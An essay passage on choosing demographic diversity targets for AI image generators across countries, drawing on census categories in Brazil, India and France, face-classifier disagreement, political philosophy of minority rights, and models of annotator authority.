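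The list has changed since the first census in 1872, which had no yellow category. People's answers have changed too. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of people who called themselves black rose by 42%, although the population grew by only 6.5%, and the number who called themselves yellow fell by 59%, according to the slides for IBGE's *Censo Demográfico 2022*. Births and deaths are unlikely to explain changes that large. Moura (2023), a reporter for the news agency Agência Brasil, quotes a researcher who says two decades of more open discussion of race have led more people to see themselves as Black. The fall in the yellow category may instead be due to a message about that category that IBGE added to the 2022 questionnaire.

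The share of Brazilians counted as Black depends on the definition. Activists and Brazil's Racial Equality Statute combine *preta* and *parda* into one group, *negra*, which IBGE doesn't officially do. Black people are 10.2% of Brazilians if only *preta* is counted and 55.5% if *parda* is included. A developer who wanted images to match Brazil's population would first have to choose a definition, and that choice would determine whether Black people were a minority or the majority. The *negra* share also varies by region. It is 76% in the North and 27% in the South, according to a census bulletin on gov.br, the Brazilian government's website.

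Singapore's government usually divides its population into Chinese, Malay, Indian and Others. But around 2000 its census form listed 13 ethnic or dialect groups, including Hokkien, Teochew, Cantonese, Hakka and Hainanese, all of which count as "Chinese" in the four-way division.

India's census recognises no racial or ethnic groups, as Bhatt, Dev and colleagues note in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), a paper on bias in language software. It does count the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, whose members qualify for reservations, which are quotas in education and government institutions for groups with a history of exclusion.

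France limits such counting by law. In 2007 parliament passed an immigration bill with an article that would have allowed studies revealing people's ethnic origins. The Constitutional Council struck the article down on the procedural ground that it was unrelated to the rest of the bill. The Council also said, in a passage quoted in Vie publique's *Faut-il élaborer des statistiques ethniques*, that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race. Names, nationalities and ancestors' birthplaces can still help to reveal discrimination. The argument continued after the decision, according to Jugnot's paper for a colloquium of the French statistics institute. In 2009 the government set up a committee on measuring diversity, and opponents of ethnic statistics responded with a rival one.

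### What 138 census forms have in common

In 2008, the sociologist Ann Morning published a survey of 138 national census forms from 1995 to 2004. Of these, 87 asked about ethnicity in some form, and most of the 87 used the word "ethnicity" or its equivalent. Only 13 used "race". Of those, 11 came from the former slave societies of the Americas or from territories linked to them, and none came from Europe or Asia. The survey is weakest on Africa, where it covers only 42% of countries.

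The possible answers differed even more than the questions. Romania offered Romanian, Hungarian, Roma, German and Other. Laos had 48 codes. Guyana listed "Portuguese" separately from "white", and 27 countries let people write in any answer.

The United Nations concluded in its 1998 census guidance that the relevant groups vary too much for it to recommend any international criteria. Morning disagreed. Nearly all the forms ask about membership of a community that shares a line of descent, so a body such as the UN could advise on how to ask about that. The two positions are compatible if the same question can be used in different societies but gets different answers. For example, a developer could ask people in both Romania and Guyana which communities of descent they recognise, but would need a different list of groups for each country.

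In a later presentation to the UN, Morning cited research on Latin America which found that ending the official use of ethnic categories doesn't end ethnic inequalities. If an image generator never drew a Black French doctor, France's lack of official ethnic statistics would make the omission harder to prove, but viewers could still notice it.

### Different lines of disadvantage

Census categories record how a state classifies its people, but they don't always show who gets left out. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice for at least ten years. They used the interviews and published statistics to identify seven grounds on which AI could treat Indians unfairly: caste, gender, religion, disability, class,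 ethnicity, and gender identity and sexual orientation.

Bhatt and colleagues treat caste and region as specific to India, and gender, religion, disability and sexual orientation as categories that matter in many countries but take local forms. They leave out class because they see it as cutting across the others. Region includes much of what outsiders would call ethnicity, since most Indian states have a dominant group with its own language. People from the north-east face racist abuse in other parts of the country, and a worldwide list with one entry for "Indian" would not show this.

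The names of the major religions mean roughly the same thing everywhere, but the social position of their followers varies between societies. Christians, for example, are the majority in most Western countries and a small minority in India.

Gender categories also vary between societies. The hijra community, whose members are intersex or transgender, has a long history in South Asia and its own way of life. Sambasivan and colleagues report that hijras often share a home, and that software built around family units may treat such a household as fraudulent or miss it. A target that counts only men and women would leave hijras out, and a Western category such as "non-binary" might give a generator no information about how they live.

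The Indian research also has limitations. Sambasivan and colleagues held all their interviews in English, and 25 of the 36 people were men. Bhatt and colleagues asked six Indian annotators which associations with various groups were common stereotypes. This worked for region and religion, but the answers on caste and gender identity were unreliable, possibly because the annotators, though Indian, didn't know those groups well enough.

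One of their experiments shows why a borrowed list matters even for gender. They compared two language models, mBERT and MuRIL, which was trained on much more Indian text. They put men's and women's names into sentences with a blank, let each model fill the blank, and counted the words that were statistically significantly associated with one gender. MuRIL looked less biased than mBERT with American names, but the test with Indian names showed that it had learned more stereotypes, since it recognised those names better. The experiment used text, but the same mistake could easily happen with pictures if a tester used only prompts about people called Mary and John.

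### Traits that a face doesn't show

Religion, like caste, is hard to show in a picture because a face doesn't reveal it. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, people and software in India infer these identities from neighbourhood, language and spending, as well as from names, clothes and work. The meaning of such signs can change over a short distance. One interviewee pointed out that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but can mark its owner as the richest person in a village. Skin tone is a weak guide because it corresponds less closely to Indian social groups than to race in the West, so a generator that showed several skin tones equally often might still depict no Muslims or Dalits.

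An image generator has to express an invisible trait through something visible, and clothing is the easiest choice. In the pictures described in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), a Christian character has a cross, a Jewish one a kippah and a Mormon one a white shirt and tie. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) gives more awkward examples from India. A Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap, while a Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap in the operating theatre. A Muslim bowler in the national cricket team also wore a skullcap, although many of India's Muslim cricketers have bowled without one. The researchers selected these individual pictures, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

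The same thing happens to groups in rich countries. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for images of Americans wearing caps, they got baseball caps, but when they asked for Indigenous Americans wearing caps, the people still had feathered headdresses.

Image generators sometimes add religious imagery when the user hasn't mentioned religion. *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages* (2024) reports that prompts in the Arabic script, which Urdu uses, produced men in Muslim caps and women in burkhas or niqabs. Prompts in Devanagari, which Hindi uses, produced Hindu gods, priests and temples, and Punjabi prompts in Gurmukhi often produced people in turbans in front of a Sikh place of worship. The generators had apparently learned to associate each script with a religion, and applied that association to everyone who wrote in it.

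Surnames and first names have a similar effect on occupation and setting. Singh and colleagues found that Gemini placed a man with a lower-caste Muslim name in front of a meat shop, and a person with a Christian name and no surname beside fishing boats in Kerala. When they asked for people praying together, some pairs that included a lower-caste name appeared at a small village or street shrine, while other pairs appeared at a large temple. Each image is a guess about how someone lives, based on their name. No single detail is false, since Muslims do run meat shops.

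This makes a diversity target hard to apply to invisible traits. Suppose 14 of 100 pictures of Indians show Muslims, in line with the census, and five of those 14 people wear a cap or headscarf. An auditor who goes by clothing would count only five Muslims and report a shortage. To raise the visible number to 14, the developer would have to either put every Muslim in religious dress or, if the share wearing it stayed the same, show Muslims in about 39 of the 100 pictures. Pakistani participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* complained about the first outcome. One said that pictures of Muslim cities made it seem as if people there "don't have a life" outside religion.

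Developers could avoid part of this by counting before the image model draws anything. If prompt revision gives each imagined person a name and a religion, the developer can count those descriptions and leave the clothing varied. The image model may still add a skullcap because of the name, so somebody would have to check the pictures as well. Viewers also may not realise that an ordinarily dressed doctor is meant to be Muslim, and then the picture does little for those who hoped to see Muslims represented.

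Another approach is to count symbols instead of people. A developer can measure how often images include unrequested symbols, such as the Hindu deities and forehead marks that Gemini added to offices and schools, without deciding anybody's religion. Singh and colleagues propose similar tests for caste, based on which food or buildings a generator treats as typically Indian. They also agree with Ghosh that collecting caste data to make AI fairer could itself lead to more discrimination, which is a good reason to prefer such tests to a classifier that guesses people's caste.

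### The same racial labels on different faces

Race is at least partly visible, and many tests of image generators depend on this because they use software to sort the people in the pictures by race. The software learns its categories from collections of labelled faces. OpenAI's seven categories, for instance, are the same as those of FairFace, a widely used collection.

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether racial labels mean the same thing across face datasets. They reduced FairFace and three other datasets to the same four categories (Asian, Black, South Asian and White) and trained a separate classifier on each dataset. Each classifier approximates the rules its dataset's labellers used, so if those rules were the same, the four classifiers should agree.

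Each classifier matched the labels in its own collection for 81% to 93% of faces it hadn't trained on. On the other three collections the average was 72% to 81%. Khan and Fu then measured agreement among the classifiers with Fleiss' κ, which corrects for chance. If *P* is the share of pairs of classifiers that agree on a face, averaged over all faces, and *P*ₑ is the share expected from chance,

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

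If four labels are equally common, the agreement expected by chance (*P*ₑ) is 25%, so classifiers that agreed 80% of the time would score 0.73. The average score was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White.

Khan and Fu suspected that "Black" appeared to be the most reliable category because the collections contained a narrow range of Black faces. To check, they gathered 27 to 49 pictures for each of eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region.

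| Region | Group with more agreement | κ | Group with less agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian | 0.89 | Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic | 0.94 | Sardinian | 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean | 0.96 | Filipino | 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali | 0.70 | Balochi | 0.35 |

In every region, the classifiers agreed about one group much more than about the other. Each category seems to have a stereotypical member, such as an Icelander for "White", and to become unreliable for people who look different from that member. The samples are small, but a gap in agreement between 0.94 and 0.49 is too large to dismiss.

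Khan and Fu's evidence that the collections follow *conflicting* rules is weaker. They trained three classifiers on separate thirds of one collection and found that these usually agreed with each other more than classifiers from different collections did, despite having less data. But agreement was only about 3% to 9% higher on average. Classifiers from the same collection also disagreed often, so many of the faces must have been hard to place. A newer, more accurate model can't fix that, because it isn't clear what the accurate label for a Balochi face would be.

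The racial shares reported for an image generator therefore depend partly on the classifier. The problem is worst for the people a diverse set ought to include. Khan and Fu point out that many people in north-east India look East Asian to outsiders. On a four-group list such as DivBench's, a picture of a woman from Nagaland would probably be classified as East Asian. A test that counted only Indians as correct would then mark the picture as a mistake, so a developer could raise its score by removing it.

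### The dispute over Brazil

Scholars were arguing about exported identity categories long before image generators existed. In 1999 the French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Loïc Wacquant accused American "cultural imperialists" of distorting how Brazilians think about race. According to *US Foundations and Racial Reasoning in Brazil* (Telles, 2003), they claimed that American foundations made Brazilian researchers adopt American-style affirmative action, promoted American-style Black movements and divided people into black and white. They singled out a 1994 book on Brazil by the American political scientist Michael Hanchard.

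Part of the charge is easy to support. A strict division into black and white leaves out *parda*, the most common racial category in Brazil's census. A developer who applied that division to generated images would have to put nearly half the population into a category they hadn't chosen. A list that includes "Latino" can have the opposite problem of being too broad, because a developer could count almost every Brazilian as Latino and then meet the target with images of white Brazilians.

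The historian John French, in 2000, and Hanchard, in 2003, objected that Bourdieu and Wacquant had overlooked Brazil's own Black movements. Hanchard argued that by treating each nation as a separate case, the two sociologists missed how Afro-Brazilian politics and the American civil rights movement had come into contact through a Black politics that crossed borders. On this view, Brazilian activists could have adopted an idea from the United States because it described something they already knew, and weren't necessarily victims of it.

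The census gives some support to the reply. Brazil began asking about colour in 1872, when slavery was still legal there, so colour as a category needed no American foundation to introduce it. What remains in dispute is the decision to combine *preta* and *parda*. In 2022, 25.8% of white people had a degree, compared with 12.3% of brown people and 11.7% of black people, according to Crusoé's *População com ensino superior cresce, mas não chega a 20% no Brasil*. On this measure the two groups are almost identical, and both are far behind white Brazilians. Whoever first thought of combining them, the combined category picks out a real disadvantage. (Other measures might separate the two. And "not white" would be a poor description of the disadvantaged, since 44.1% of people in the yellow category had degrees.)

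So a category can come from abroad and still describe a real local injustice. Caste also supports this conclusion. British colonial surveys helped turn varied local hierarchies into a single set of administrative categories for all of India, but Singh and colleagues stress that colonialism didn't invent caste. Rejecting the official categories because of their colonial history would remove one of the few ways to show whom caste excludes.

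A locally made list or dataset can still be unfair. Sambasivan and colleagues describe how a face-recognition service for police in eight Indian states retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars to reduce its bias. But the stars were overwhelmingly fair-skinned and able-bodied.

It is better to judge a category by whether local people recognise it and whether it tracks a disadvantage there than by where it originated. *Negra* clearly tracks a disadvantage, but whether people recognise it is more disputed. A developer can take account of both criteria by keeping the census answers separate and combining them only to check for exclusion. In a set of 20 pictures of Brazilians, matching the census would mean about nine brown people, nine white and two black. If the developer counted only the combined *negra* group, 11 light-brown people would meet the target even if the set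 included nobody who identifies as *preta*.

### Which traits travel best

Gender is the strongest candidate for a worldwide list. Sambasivan and colleagues put women at 48.5% of Indians, and IBGE counted 94.2 men for every 100 women in Brazil, or 51.5% women. Equal shares and population shares therefore give almost the same target, which isn't true of religion or ethnicity. Both the Indian and the American research include gender, and it is easier for software to recognise than most of the alternatives. The list still needs local additions such as hijras, and the shares match the general population but not individual professions.

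Age carries over nearly as well, because a person's age is the same in every country, but the right share for each age group depends on the country. In Brazil, the median age is 35 overall and 25 among indigenous people. Disability is also relevant everywhere, and some disabilities are visible. The evidence from the two dwarfism organisations suggests that the trait carries over but that people differ in how they want it shown.

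Religions keep the same names across societies, but a developer needs local knowledge to tell which religion is dominant and can't verify from faces whether the images meet a religious target. Racial categories apply best in the Americas, though even there the United States and Brazil define them differently. Caste is the most local of these traits, though Indians who emigrate may keep its distinctions. Leaving caste off a worldwide list would make no difference in Brazil, but the list would then miss one of the main forms of exclusion in India.

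This ranking is inferred from censuses and from research on a few countries, mainly India. A more direct test would be to ask people in many countries to sort the same generated pictures into groups they choose themselves. If viewers in Lagos, Lima and Seoul mostly agreed about gender and age but divided the pictures into different ethnic groups, it would make sense to use a short common list of categories with local additions.

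## Whether local goals must answer to a shared principle

People who choose their own categories can leave a group out just as a foreign developer can. If upper-caste Indians set the goals for generated pictures of India, for example, they might leave out Dalits. Supporters of local goals need some way to protect people whom the local majority, or a community's own spokespeople, would rather not show.

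### Contextualism and relativism

Contextualism is the view that one principle applies everywhere but requires different things in different circumstances. For example, a doctor who gives a child a smaller dose than an adult applies the same theory of medicine to both. Relativism is the view that the principles themselves can be right for one society and wrong for another, with no further standard for comparing them.

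The advertising agencies in London and Delhi illustrate contextualism. One possible principle is that a collection of pictures shouldn't show only the group that dominates where people use the pictures. Ten pictures of North Indian Hindu families meet this principle in London but fail it in Delhi. The same principle explains both verdicts because the dominant group differs between the two cities.

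A disagreement supports relativism only if it remains when both sides agree about the facts. Such disagreements probably exist, since someone in Delhi could know how many Muslims live there and still think that advertisements shouldn't show them. But a disagreement about principles doesn't prove that each side is right within its own society. The case doesn't refute relativism either, because a relativist can accept both verdicts and add that the principle applies only to societies that accept it.

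Relativism would also do little for the people left out. If a principle holds in a society because people there accept it, someone has to decide whose acceptance counts. If it is the majority's, a Dalit who objects to the pictures is mistaken. If Dalits count as a society of their own, they and the upper castes are each right by their own standards, and the developer still has to decide which pictures to show.

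People who sound like relativists often still rely on a shared principle. In Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*, Anja Thieme, who co-leads the Community Library project, says "there isn't a ground truth for how people should be represented" and that people need to define representation collectively. This denies that a developer can look up the correct picture of a blind Kenyan, but it assumes that the people shown should have a say, in Kenya and the United States alike. Kiden and colleagues also reject a universal ranking, but want members of every culture to judge pictures of their own culture.

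Fear of imposing foreign values can still push people towards relativism. In *Multiculturalism without Culture*, the political theorist Anne Phillips describes how anxiety about cultural imperialism made it hard for feminists to call any practice oppressive to women. A developer with the same anxiety might accept whatever the most prominent local organisation asked for.

### One principle in two countries

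One possible shared principle is that images of a place should not systematically leave out any group that lives there or show it only in demeaning ways. This is a minimum, so it leaves open whether groups should appear equally often or in proportion to their population, and which clothes or festivals to show.

"Systematically" needs a definition, because small groups are often missing by chance. To tell the difference, a developer could make enough pictures that a generator matching the population would have a 95% chance of including the group at least once.

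| Group | Share of the population | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes, India | 16.6% | 17 |
| Muslims, India | 14.2% | 20 |
| Scheduled Tribes, India | 8.6% | 34 |
| Black (*preta*) people, Brazil | 10.2% | 28 |
| Indigenous people, Brazil | 0.6% | 498 |

In India, applying the principle means looking at religion, caste and region. A generator could draw plenty of Dalits but make them all labourers. Counting would miss this failure, but the part of the principle about demeaning pictures covers it. The principle still allows a picture of a Dalit street cleaner, as long as other pictures show Dalits as teachers or shopkeepers.

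For Brazil, a developer would leave out caste, check the representation of *preta* and *parda* people separately, and need about 500 pictures to draw any conclusion about indigenous people. A country where caste matters needs a different list of groups to check, but the reason for each list is the same.

Because the principle concerns the place depicted, it also applies to pictures of India seen outside India. If a London publisher illustrated a whole textbook on India with North Indian Hindu families, the book would violate the principle, even though its pictures would differ from what is typical in London.

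The minimum is quite low. A generator that showed Dalits in 5% of its pictures, less than a third of their share of the population, would still include at least one Dalit in a set of 17 about 58% of the time. Repeating the test would reveal the shortage, but someone would have to decide how large a shortage is acceptable.

The principle also needs an exception for groups that choose to be absent. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then kept the data from companies. They argued that sharing it would let businesses with no connection to the language shape its future. A community could reasonably decide the same about its pictures, so the principle should forbid only absence that others impose.

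### Thick and thin morality

It may seem odd that a principle could bind both India and Brazil without belonging to the country of whoever wrote it down. The American philosopher Michael Walzer offers an explanation in *Thick and Thin*, first published in 1994 and reissued in 2019. A thick morality is full of one society's history and culture. A thin one consists of what people elsewhere can recognise in it. (Qadri and colleagues' "thick evaluations" use the word in a related sense, for descriptions rich in local meaning.)

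Walzer begins with marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". Watching on television in another country, he understood at once that they wanted their leaders to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests. He couldn't learn from the signs how the marchers thought a country should share out its wealth, and they may not have agreed about that.

On this account, people start from their own thick morality and discover that parts of it recur in others, rather than starting from a universal code and adding local details. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* quotes a description of the moral minimum as "some reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities". These features include objections to tyranny, brutality and oppression of the poor.

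There is some reason to put the candidate principle on that list. Dalits in India, Pakistani Muslims and people with dwarfism in two countries have objected to pictures that leave them out or demean them, each for reasons drawn from their own history. But the evidence comes from a few studies. Being left out of generated pictures is also a milder wrong than arbitrary arrest, so agreement about it may be less widespread.

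Walzer's theory also implies that a shared principle can't produce a complete diversity target. He thinks that questions about how to distribute goods belong to thick moralities, and how to divide pictures among groups is such a question. Even "demeaning" needs a local interpretation. The American lead in the dwarfism project would have found it validating to see some pictures of strangers staring, but an outsider might have removed all such pictures as insulting.

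### Protection from outsiders and from one's own group

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of power that a group might claim. External protections limit what the wider society can do to the group, while internal restrictions limit what the group's own members can do. He defends external protections when they make groups more equal, and he opposes internal restrictions.

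A rule that lets Kashmiri Muslims reject AI-generated images that mock them is an external protection, because it shields the group from outsiders. If their leaders used the same rule to block images of women without hijabs, it would become an internal restriction, because it would limit the group's own members. The Kashmiri woman who asked to see such women would then need protection from her own representatives as well as from the developer.

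Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, argues that individual rights alone don't protect minorities, because a state can make a minority powerless without violating any member's civil or political rights. The state can encourage outsiders to settle in the minority's region, redraw internal boundaries, or choose which language to use officially. Choosing the reference population for a diversity target is much like redrawing boundaries, since a developer can make Sikhs prominent by choosing Punjab or nearly invisible by choosing India.

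The American political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought that defenders of group rights, including Kymlicka, paid too little attention to power inside groups, especially in the home. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (Okin, 1997), she recalls the French dispute of the late 1980s over whether girls of North African descent could wear headscarves at school. Secularists, some feminists and far-right nationalists opposed allowing headscarves, while much of the left defended it. Hardly anyone discussed polygamy, which the government had quietly allowed among immigrants. When reporters finally interviewed the wives, they found that the women could barely tolerate it. Someone who consulted only the husbands would have wrongly concluded that the whole community valued the practice.

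Okin concluded that women, particularly younger women, should take part in negotiations about group rights. The literary theorist Homi Bhabha replied, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, that seeking out "non-co-opted" younger women smacked of "divide and rule". He has a point, since a company that picks the dissenters it likes is replacing the community's leaders with representatives it chose itself. Choosing participants at random would reduce this problem, because neither the leaders nor the company would control who took part.

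Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict. But Kukathas gives priority to toleration, and elsewhere relies on people's freedom to leave groups that treat them badly. That freedom doesn't solve the problem for generated images, because generators will go on showing Kashmiri women in the same way even if a Kashmiri woman leaves her community.

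### Whether liberal pluralism can be exported

Governments have already tried to spread a principle about minorities from one region to another. After communism collapsed, Western countries pressed states in central and eastern Europe to adopt Western models of minority rights. *Can Liberal Pluralism be Exported?* (Kymlicka and Opalski, 2002) contains Kymlicka's case for the policy and replies from 15 commentators.

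Kymlicka argues that no state is culturally neutral, because every state has to choose a language for its schools and names for its towns, and usually chooses the majority's. He concludes that minorities should get the same powers to maintain their cultures, "subject to the same liberal limitations", in a passage Bruce Robbins quotes in a review for *Radical Philosophy*. A minority that runs its own schools therefore has to treat people in its territory as fairly as it expects the state to treat it. Likewise, a community that gains control over how image generators depict it takes on the same duty towards its own minorities.

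George Schöpflin's reply, *Liberal Pluralism and Post-Communism*, argues that democratic and pluralist principles work only where they match local political, social and cultural realities. A contextualist can agree if this means adapting how people apply a principle, but if the principle lapses wherever the majority resists it, the majority can veto the minority's protection.

Inder Singh (2002), in *Minorities, Justice and Security in Post-Communist Europe*, points out that elites can define and manipulate a minority's claims, and that minorities can themselves be intolerant. This criticism applies even more to generated pictures, because national minorities often have parties and elections, while a developer may hear from a single organisation that few of the minority's members know about.

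Robbins objects to the pressure used to export the standards. Romania's politicians accepted them "sometimes against their personal beliefs", according to one contributor, because NATO and the European Union required the country to settle minority problems before joining. Their adoption is therefore poor evidence that Romanians shared the standards, though that doesn't make the standards wrong. According to the Wilson Center's *The Internationalization of Minority Rights in Postcommunist Europe*, a related problem is that common standards imply an agreement about what minorities can legitimately claim. An American company that applies its own principle through a product people already depend on would be in much the same position as NATO.

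Robbins also criticises Kymlicka's definition of a national minority as a group that had a complete society in its historic homeland before a larger state absorbed it. The definition covers the Québécois but leaves out immigrants, refugees, African Americans and the Roma of eastern Europe. Kymlicka thinks these groups mainly need easier integration. But a developer who used his definition to decide which groups must appear in images would leave out some of the groups most likely to be missing already. The candidate principle avoids this by covering any group that lives in the place, however it got there.

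### A common minimum in European law

The European Court of Human Rights has long combined a common minimum standard with local choice. It hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, and gives each government some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation, in applying the convention.

In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), a publisher complained that English authorities had seized a Danish book for schoolchildren because of its chapter on sex, although the book circulated freely in much of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of free speech. It reasoned that Europe had no uniform idea of morals and that national authorities could better judge what their society required, though the court would still supervise them.

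Five years later, *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* limited this latitude. Northern Ireland still treated sex between men as a crime, and the government pointed to conservative opinion there. The court had accepted local morality as a reason to restrict a book. It agreed that opinion in Northern Ireland was different, but held that this did not justify criminalizing a minority and that the law violated the right to private life.

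The margin's width depends on what is at stake and how far European countries agree. *Alajos Kiss v Hungary* (2010) concerned a man who had lost the right to vote because he was under partial guardianship for a psychiatric condition. The court held that the margin is much narrower when a restriction affects a vulnerable group that has faced considerable discrimination in the past.

A developer could adopt the same structure by giving people in each country wide latitude to choose which clothing, scenery and festivals to show. They would have very little say over whether a group appears at all, and the least say when that group has historically been excluded.

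The European model also has a known weakness in protecting minorities. In *S.A.S. v France* (2014), the court gave France a wide margin and allowed a ban on full-face veils in public, although the ban fell mainly on a small number of Muslim women. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that the margin is inappropriate in conflicts between a majority and a minority, because the minority can't rely on domestic politics to protect it. Developers who borrow the model should take that criticism seriously.

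They would also need something like the court. Jeffrey Dudgeon could bring a case against his government, but people who never appear in generated pictures have no such option unless the developer creates a complaints process and publishes the counts they would need as evidence.

### Who speaks for a community

A minimum leaves most decisions to local people, so it still matters which people make them. Qadri and colleagues point out that AI researchers and anonymous evaluators usually choose how to measure representation, often with little experience of the culture shown.

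Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks what status such judgements have. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people called annotators compare a language model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. The same question arises when people rate pictures. Coyne distinguishes three models:

| Model | What a rating is | Whom to ask | What a developer who disagrees should do |
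|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | A stand-in for the developer's own judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Overrule it |
| Evidence | A clue to a fact, or to what a community thinks | Experts, or a sample of the community | Weigh it with other evidence |
| Authority | A decision | A random or representative group | Normally accept it |

A company is inconsistent if it gives local people authority over its diversity targets but also expects those targets to extend its own principle. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT language model, it preferred annotators who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. This made sense because the researchers openly wanted the model to follow their own preferences. If a company screened Dalit reviewers in the same way, it would lose the ones whose judgement it most needed. Averaging reviewers' ratings can have a similar effect, because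 it treats a minority's objections as noise. Coyne calls the resulting neglect of minority preferences "majoritarian collapse".

The inconsistency can also mislead the public. A company might announce that a community decided how its pictures should look, even though the company chose the reviewers, wrote the questions and could overrule the answers. The community would then seem responsible for decisions the company still controlled, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

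*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites Coyne's authority model to justify training each scorer on one community lead's ratings. But Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just by being an annotator. He suggests that annotators gain authority when the developer has agreed to accept their decisions and they are a random or representative group, which a single lead is not.

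The leads may also have authority through consent or democratic representation, which Coyne mentions as possible sources. The Kenyan vision organisation represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges, and its lead consulted more than 50 people over three months, far more consultation than most annotators do. But the leads volunteered for the role, so their claim to authority is weaker than if the members had elected them.

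The evidence model fits the project better. Months of consultation made the leads good judges of what their members wanted, but they could still be wrong, and other members could show it. The repeat ratings from one lead measured how consistent he was, not how well he reflected other members' views. The researchers could ask a few dozen members, including rural and elderly ones, to rate some of the same pictures. If they disagreed sharply with the lead, the scorer would have learned his taste rather than theirs.

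Even a wider panel would exclude some people. Thieme and colleagues worked through advocacy organisations partly to avoid treating all blind people as one community, but they acknowledge that power relations between an organisation and its members vary, and that no form of participation is perfectly inclusive. Birhane and colleagues add that the people excluded are typically the worst-off, such as those who can't read well, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks. They warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power.

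*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), which plans a collection of queer people's speech, addresses this problem by having organisers ask who might be left out, and why, before they set a project's goals. For example, the network Queer in AI would be a convenient partner, but most of its members come from rich countries and speak English. A developer could require a written answer to the same question with every local goal. Others could then see where to look for the people left out, though the answer alone wouldn't include them.

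### When a representative body leaves people out

Better representation can't solve every case. Suppose Roma make up 4% of a European country's population, and many people there despise them. A developer asks a national assembly of 100 randomly chosen citizens to decide how pictures of the country should look, and promises to follow its decision. The assembly matches the census, so it includes four Roma. It decides, by 88 votes to 12, that images generated from underspecified prompts such as "a family" should never show Roma.

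This assembly meets both of Coyne's conditions for authority, and its vote is excellent evidence of what the population wants. Doubling the Roma seats to eight wouldn't change the result. Coyne accepts that annotators' discretion may have limits, but his models don't specify them.

The candidate principle counts against the decision, because it would systematically leave out Roma, a group that lives in the country. In Kymlicka's terms, Roma need an external protection against the rest of the country. They may also need protection from their own representatives. If a Roma organisation took charge of the pictures of Roma and approved only men in traditional trades, Roma women could object to this as an internal restriction.

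A developer who overrules the assembly can be accused of imposing a foreign company's values. This is a real drawback, but Roma are local people too, and those who object to the vote are expressing a local view as much as the majority is. Birhane and colleagues also argue that consultations run by private companies can't stand in for democratic politics. Even an elected parliament in Europe would be open to challenge under the Convention if it tried to exclude a minority from public life.

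Supporters of one global standard would ignore the vote, but Roma still might not appear. OpenAI's list of seven racial categories doesn't include them, so a generator could meet the target exactly without drawing any. Adding Roma would fix this, but an international list would then grow longer with each country's excluded groups. The global standard would also lose the assembly's knowledge of harmless matters, such as what an ordinary kitchen looks like there.

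A developer who matched the local population would show Roma in about 4% of the pictures, whatever the assembly decided. This works only if the census counts Roma accurately, and many don't identify themselves to officials. The developer would also have to check how the pictures portray Roma, because they could meet the 4% target and still show every Roma person begging. Matching the population also means that people in a country can't set its goals by vote.

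For those who want communities to define the goals, the answer depends on which communities count. If only the nation counts, Roma are left out. If Roma also count as a community, they can decide how pictures should show them, but not how often they should appear in pictures of "a family". Supporters of this view would have to accept an outside rule about whose wishes count, and so give up some of the local control that attracted them to it.

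With no default target, the developer would never have convened the assembly and would have stayed out of a national dispute. Users could still ask for Roma by name, but a prompt for "a family" would probably keep showing the majority group, and a prompt for "a Roma family" might return a stereotype. This view gives up any protection for people whom users don't think to request.
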